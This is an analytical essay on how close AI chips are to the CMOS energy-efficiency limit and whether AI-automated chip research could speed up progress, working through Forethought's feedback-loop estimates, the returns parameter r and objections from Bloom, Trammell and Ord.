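Design could matter more for reversible chips than for ordinary ones. Vaire made Ice River with standard CMOS transistors, so its energy saving came from a different kind of circuit rather than a better manufacturing process. Few automated tools exist for designing such circuits, and engineers mostly lay them out by hand. With help from an AI agent, Thornton built RENESIS, a tool that converts ordinary circuits into adiabatic ones. On circuits held out of its development, the tool's extra optimisation steps typically cut the estimated energy by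 another 9 percent. Better tools could bring reversible chips closer to practical use, though engineers would still need good inductors.

### What a fixed amount of energy can buy

Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules. Rubin can do 7 × 10^20 4-bit operations with that much energy. A chip at the CMOS limit could do 1.7 × 10^23, which is the most a dollar could buy at that electricity price even if the chip were free. Cheaper electricity or a reversible chip could raise this limit.

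Hardware is most of the cost of computing for now. Electricity for an H100 costs a tenth as much as the chip, according to Ho and colleagues' figures. If performance per dollar keeps growing 49 percent a year, as Epoch AI found, and energy efficiency 40 percent, the cost of electricity relative to hardware will rise about 6 percent a year, and the two will be equal in 37 years. But if energy efficiency reached its limit and stopped improving while hardware kept getting cheaper at the same rate, they would be equal within about six years.

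Competition could make electricity important sooner by reducing sellers' markups on chips. Ho and colleagues note that lifetime power costs are already becoming comparable to the cost of making AI chips. If an H100 sold for $6,000 (an invented price), electricity would be a third of the combined cost.

Once the chips at a 100-megawatt site are as efficient as possible, the site can't add computing power without a larger power connection. Worldwide computing power could still grow, because people can generate more electricity. Forethought estimates that AI could use about 300,000 times as much energy as it did in 2025 if people captured far more of the sunlight that reaches Earth and gave AI 10 to 30 percent of the electricity.

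## Forethought's model of AI improving the chips it runs on

Nvidia's H100 is about 207 times less efficient than the CMOS limit, a gap of 7.7 doublings. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the figure Ho and colleagues quoted, chips would reach the limit about 21 years after the H100's release in 2022. At Epoch AI's newer figure of two years, they would take about 15 years. Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, is still almost eight doublings from the limit when measured with 4-bit numbers, so reaching it from today would take about as long.

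Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, argue that chips could improve faster and faster once AI does the research behind them. Better chips would run more AI researchers, which would improve the chips more quickly. They put the chance that this loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at very roughly 65 percent, ignoring regulation and other human obstacles. Their estimate is for AI that does all the thinking in chip research, whereas tools like AlphaChip do only a small part of it.

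### Three loops and their order

Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions, by the same three writers, sets out the wider argument. It distinguishes three ways AI could improve the resources it runs on.

| Loop | Work that AI would take over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50 percent |
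| Chip technology | Research at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar companies | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65 percent |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80 percent |

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect training data from their own employees. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, the tasks are more varied, and the experiments need physical equipment. It expects chip production to be automated last because that needs capable robots.

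The chip technology loop includes both chip design and process research at TSMC and ASML. Design improvements take effect sooner because a factory can often start making a new design within weeks, while a new ASML machine has to be built and installed before it can be used.

The loops could also work together. Davidson and colleagues add up the loops' strengths and give software and chip technology a 75 percent chance of accelerating jointly. If each loop's chance of accelerating alone were independent of the other's, the chance that at least one would do so would already be 82.5 percent. The lower figure makes sense because both loops could fail for the same reason. For instance, extra intelligence might not help much with any kind of research.

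Forethought describes three scenarios it finds fairly plausible. In the gradual one, neither software nor chip research is enough to accelerate progress, which speeds up only once robots build factories. In the bumpy one, software improves quickly by about three orders of magnitude, then slows until chips and factories catch up. In the rapid one, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other two loops. AI-designed chips matter most in the bumpy scenario, because software alone stops delivering large gains after its initial burst.

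### How the estimate of r reaches 4

The strength of a loop depends on the returns parameter *r*, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles once. If research effort grows in proportion to the technology, each doubling of the technology takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1, and more time when *r* is below 1.

Davidson and colleagues use human population growth as an example of acceleration, because more people can produce more ideas about growing food. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 60 years to double from 1.6 billion to 3.2 billion.

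Total effort means all the research done so far, so doubling the number of researchers does not immediately double it. A 2023 report by Davidson for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives an example in which annual spending on hardware research switches from growing 5 percent a year to growing 17 percent. Cumulative spending would still take about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10 percent.

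Davidson and colleagues reach their estimate for chip technology in four steps:

| What the estimate covers | *r* |
|---|---|
| All inputs to hardware research | about 5 |
| Human thinking only | about 3 |
| The same, if better chips also make AI more capable | about 6 |
| After allowing for diminishing returns | about 4 |

The starting value comes from the Open Philanthropy report, which fitted a growth model to past spending on hardware research and gains in FLOP/$. Each doubling of cumulative spending had brought about five doublings of FLOP/$. Cumulative spending had recently been growing about 5 percent a year, so the model implies that FLOP/$ grows about 25 percent a year and doubles every 2.8 years, a little slower than Epoch AI's long-run figure of 2.5 years.

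Research also needs laboratories, test wafers and equipment, which thinking can't replace. Davidson and colleagues assume that human thought makes up 60 percent of the inputs, which lowers *r* from 5 to 3. They then double *r*, because chips that do twice as much work let a company both run twice as many AI researchers and train a more capable model, which gets more done with the same computation. Davidson had estimated that doubling the size of a training run increases output per operation two- to fourfold, and they use the lower value.

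The first three steps amount to a short formula:

*r* = 5 × 0.6 × 2 = 6

The last reduction, from 6 to 4, is a judgement. Davidson and colleagues expect returns to fall as researchers use up the easier ideas. They make a further reduction, without giving a number, because some experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They still think *r* is comfortably above 1.

The formula also gives an estimate of the loop's strength if AI did only part of the research. Suppose AI could do all physical design but nothing else, and physical design made up 5 percent of the inputs to hardware research (an invented share). Replacing 0.6 with 0.05 gives an *r* of 0.5, so the loop would fade out even before accounting for diminishing returns. With diminishing returns included, AI would have to take over more than 15 percent of all inputs before the loop could accelerate by itself.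 A perfect version of AlphaChip would therefore probably not be enough, but an AI system that also did architecture, verification and process research might be.

### How soon chips would reach the limit

Suppose AI does all the research and the research effort grows in proportion to the technology. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the pace of research, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last. The ratio of one doubling's length to the previous one's is therefore:

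*q* = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

If the first doubling takes T years, *n* doublings take:

total time = T × (1 − *q*^*n*) / (1 − *q*)

The table applies this to the 7.7 doublings between the H100 and the CMOS limit. The last two columns set T to the ordinary doubling time, which means AI starts out improving chips no faster than people do.

| *r* | Each doubling's length relative to the last | Time to the limit | If T is 2 years | If T is 2.7 years |
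|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.6T | 5 years | 7 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.2T | 6 years | 9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 7.7T | 15 years | 21 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 206T | over 400 years | over 550 years |

Whether *r* is above or below 1 matters far more than its exact value. Raising it from 2 to 3 saves a year or two, while lowering it from 1 to 0.5 adds centuries. In practice companies would not wait that long, because they would keep hiring researchers and buying chips.

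The table leaves out the boost from more capable AI. Davidson and colleagues' final *r* of 4 includes it. This is equivalent to an *r* of 2 for the chips alone, with research effort growing as the square of chip efficiency. Reaching the limit would then take only about 1.5T, or three to four years.

Davidson and colleagues' *r* is for FLOP/$, which can rise because chips get cheaper, but the CMOS limit is on FLOP/J. Energy efficiency has recently doubled every 2 years, compared with every 1.7 years for performance per dollar, so a starting *r* of about 4.2 would fit FLOP/J better than 5. That difference alone would not change the conclusion.

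### One-time gains compared with a loop

The next table shows how much a one-time improvement would shorten the wait. It uses the upper bound for AlphaChip, Jalapeño's best result against Nvidia's older chips, and the top of the range for what design could still add on today's manufacturing process.

| One-time gain | Time saved if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years | Time saved if it doubles every 2 years | Wait left out of 21 years |
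|---|---|---|---|
| 1.066 | 3 months | 10 weeks | 20.5 years |
| 1.9 | 2.5 years | 1.9 years | 18.3 years |
| 10 | 9 years | 6.6 years | 11.8 years |

With an *r* of 3, the loop would cut the same wait from 21 years to 7, so it would save more time than a tenfold improvement in design. Human engineers could achieve much of the 1.9-fold and tenfold gains without AI.

If the loop were already running, a one-time gain would save slightly more time, because the better chips would also run more AI researchers. With a multiplier of 1.066 at the start, the limit would be reached about five months sooner instead of three, assuming an *r* of 3 and a first doubling of 2.7 years. The layout tool would still have little effect on the date.

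### Moore's law and the growing number of researchers

The history of chips seems at first to contradict Davidson and colleagues. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, and found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity was also falling in every other industry they studied.

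But the same history implies a high *r*. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper, counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase in researchers is 4.2 doublings. If cumulative research grew about as fast as the number of researchers, density doubled about six times for each doubling of research, close to Davidson's figure of 5. The true value may be lower, because chip research was young in 1970, so cumulative research probably grew faster than the yearly number of researchers.

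Equitable Growth also disputes the word "harder". Chips are now about 32 million times as dense as they were in 1970, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did, and it is not surprising that it needs more people.

Both findings fit the standard equation for research, in a simple version where twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast:

rate of improvement = *c* × L × A^(1 − 1/*r*)

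*A* is the level of the technology, *L* is the research effort and *c* is a constant. With *r* at 5, the exponent is 0.8. If the number of human researchers stays the same, doubling *A* multiplies the rate of improvement by only 1.74, so the percentage growth rate falls. This is why sustaining Moore's law took more and more people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

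If AI supplies the research effort, L grows along with A, and the exponent rises to 1.8. Doubling A then makes improvement 3.5 times as fast, so the growth rate rises. Bloom and colleagues' evidence that constant effort is not enough therefore doesn't by itself count against the loop, because the loop depends on growing effort.

The history cannot establish whether *r* will stay high. It covers a period when engineers could keep making transistors smaller, but the remaining doublings have to come increasingly from lower voltages, new materials and different transistor structures. Ord (2026) argues more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that nobody can tell from a finite stretch of past returns whether a process will explode.

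### Can a million researchers replace time?

With an *r* of 5, chips could reach the limit quickly even without a feedback loop. A 207-fold gain would need total research to grow only 2.9-fold. Current research adds about 5 percent to the total each year, so at constant effort this would take 38 years. If AI increased the effort tenfold and it stayed at that level, this would take 3.8 years.

This calculation treats people and time as interchangeable. A million researchers working for one day count the same as 2,700 working for a year, but the million could not finish a year's experiments in a day. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) criticises growth models for assuming that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed.

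Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No matter how many engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later. Someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once, could shorten this process, but engineers would first have to develop them, which also takes research.

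Whether progress still accelerates then depends on how fast people or AI systems get better at dividing up research. If this ability improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, Trammell finds that the usual models remain correct. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress explodes later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause an explosion, but says nobody has properly measured how well research can be divided.

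Chip research looks hard to parallelize because so much of it depends on real wafers. Engineers can test thousands of layouts at once in software, but changes to manufacturing still need physical trials. More AI researchers could plan better experiments and, with enough equipment, run more of them side by side, but they would still have to wait for the factory to finish each batch of wafers before seeing the results.

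Davidson's 2023 model includes a limit of this kind. It assumes that equipment does some research tasks that neither people nor AI can do, so unlimited AI researchers with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research by about 100-fold at most. Davidson calls this figure a wild guess. It is also generous, since a tenfold increase would be enough in the calculation above. A twofold or threefold limit would matter much more.

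### A minimum time for each round

Ord examines how long one round of a feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. For chips, one round means designing a better chip, making it, and using it to run AI that can help design the next one.

A simple 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff sets no minimum on how long each round of improvement takes. In Ord's account of it, AI researchers take over the work behind Moore's law, and each doubling of computing speed also doubles their speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and computing power becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least some fixed time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

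Physical limits would keep computing power from becoming infinite, but a minimum doubling time also matters well below those limits. With an *r* of 3 and a first doubling of 2.7 years, the formula for total time gives about 7 years to the CMOS limit. If the same formula continued to Forethought's limit of three million times today's efficiency, the remaining 14 doublings would take about 11 weeks altogether, whereas making a single batch of logic chips takes about 12 weeks.

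A more realistic minimum for each round is 18 months, the time OpenAI needed to design, make and test Jalapeño. If each round took at least that long and at most doubled efficiency, chips would need about 12 or 13 years to reach the limit, instead of 5 to 7. That would still be sooner than the 15 to 21 years of ordinary progress, but by a much smaller margin. AI might get more than one doubling from each round, and with two, chips would reach the limit in about six years.

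Some rounds of improvement take far longer than others. Ord estimates that developing a better way of training models takes months, while designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method ASML's most advanced machines use, would take decades. He thinks AI could shorten these times substantially but not eliminate them. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, he finds it plausible that each would still bring a fixed percentage improvement. In that case, growth might speed up as AI takes over research, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then slow as the technology approaches a ceiling.

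Forethought gives two replies to the objection that the slowest steps will set the pace. The first is that AI will start by automating the steps with short delays, and the resulting progress will help shorten the longer delays. The second is that the slowest steps may contribute little. Forethought thinks chip design and ASML's research drive progress more than basic materials science, which can take much longer to reach a product.

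The first reply is reasonable, but the gains from better design are limited. If design can make chips 2 to 10 times as efficient on today's process, that is one to three of the nearly eight doublings. These gains could arrive early and give AI more computing power to work on the rest. The second reply is weaker for energy efficiency. Most of the distance to the CMOS limit depends on voltage, insulation and transistor structure, and improving these may well require new materials.

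### When returns fall along the way

Davidson and colleagues agree that *r* must drop below 1 as a technology approaches its limits, so any acceleration is one part of an S-shaped curve. Their estimate of 4 is for the start of that curve. The times in the table above, however, are based on a constant *r* all the way to the limit.

Suppose instead that *r* is 3 for the first four doublings, 1 for the next two, and 0.5 for the rest. These values are invented, but they follow the expected pattern. The first four doublings, a 16-fold gain, would take 2.3T, almost as long as the whole path takes when *r* stays at 3. The remaining gain, a factor of about 13, would take another 5T. The whole path would therefore take 7.3T, nearly the same as when *r* is 1 throughout.

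Strong early acceleration therefore would not necessarily bring chips to the limit much sooner. It could still matter a great deal to AI developers, who would have chips 16 times as efficient after five or six years instead of eight to eleven. Forethought's limit is much higher, and if reversible computing or another technology offers many more doublings beyond CMOS, researchers could switch to it before returns fell so far. But they would first have to make the new technology competitive, which might take several slow rounds of its own.

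### Models from 2025 and 2026

Later models are more explicit about how much of the research AI would have to do. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) finds that AI's effect on any field depends mainly on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are in the rest.

In Davidson's 2023 model, automating a fraction *x* of research tasks speeds up research by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*), because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. With unlimited AI for the automated tasks, the maximum is 1/(1 − *x*)³ under Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks. As a rough calculation, automating 5 percent of chip research would make it 5 to 17 percent faster, and automating half would make it two to eight times as fast. The speedup grows steeply as fewer tasks remain for people, so small gains today don't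 rule out large ones later.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) has the most optimistic of the newer results. Its model links several research sectors, so that progress in one helps the others, and lets higher economic output fund more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Davidson and colleagues report that this still happens with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The 5 percent condition is much easier to meet than the full automation of chip research in the 2025 estimate, but software research drives most of the growth in this simulation.

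Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about software. They measure AI capabilities on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope result.

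Forethought's calculation holds computing power fixed, so it leaves out the effect of better chips. In its framework, the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links, and the strengths of separate loops add up. A chip loop would therefore lower the 15 percent that software research has to reach. The size of the reduction would depend on the chip loop's weakest link, which is probably the step from more AI research to better manufacturing.

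A feedback loop can exist without being strong enough to make progress accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long powered better chip-design tools. Chips improved exponentially throughout that time, but companies had to keep hiring more researchers to maintain the pace. AI would change this only if it could replace those researchers, including those working on transistors and manufacturing.
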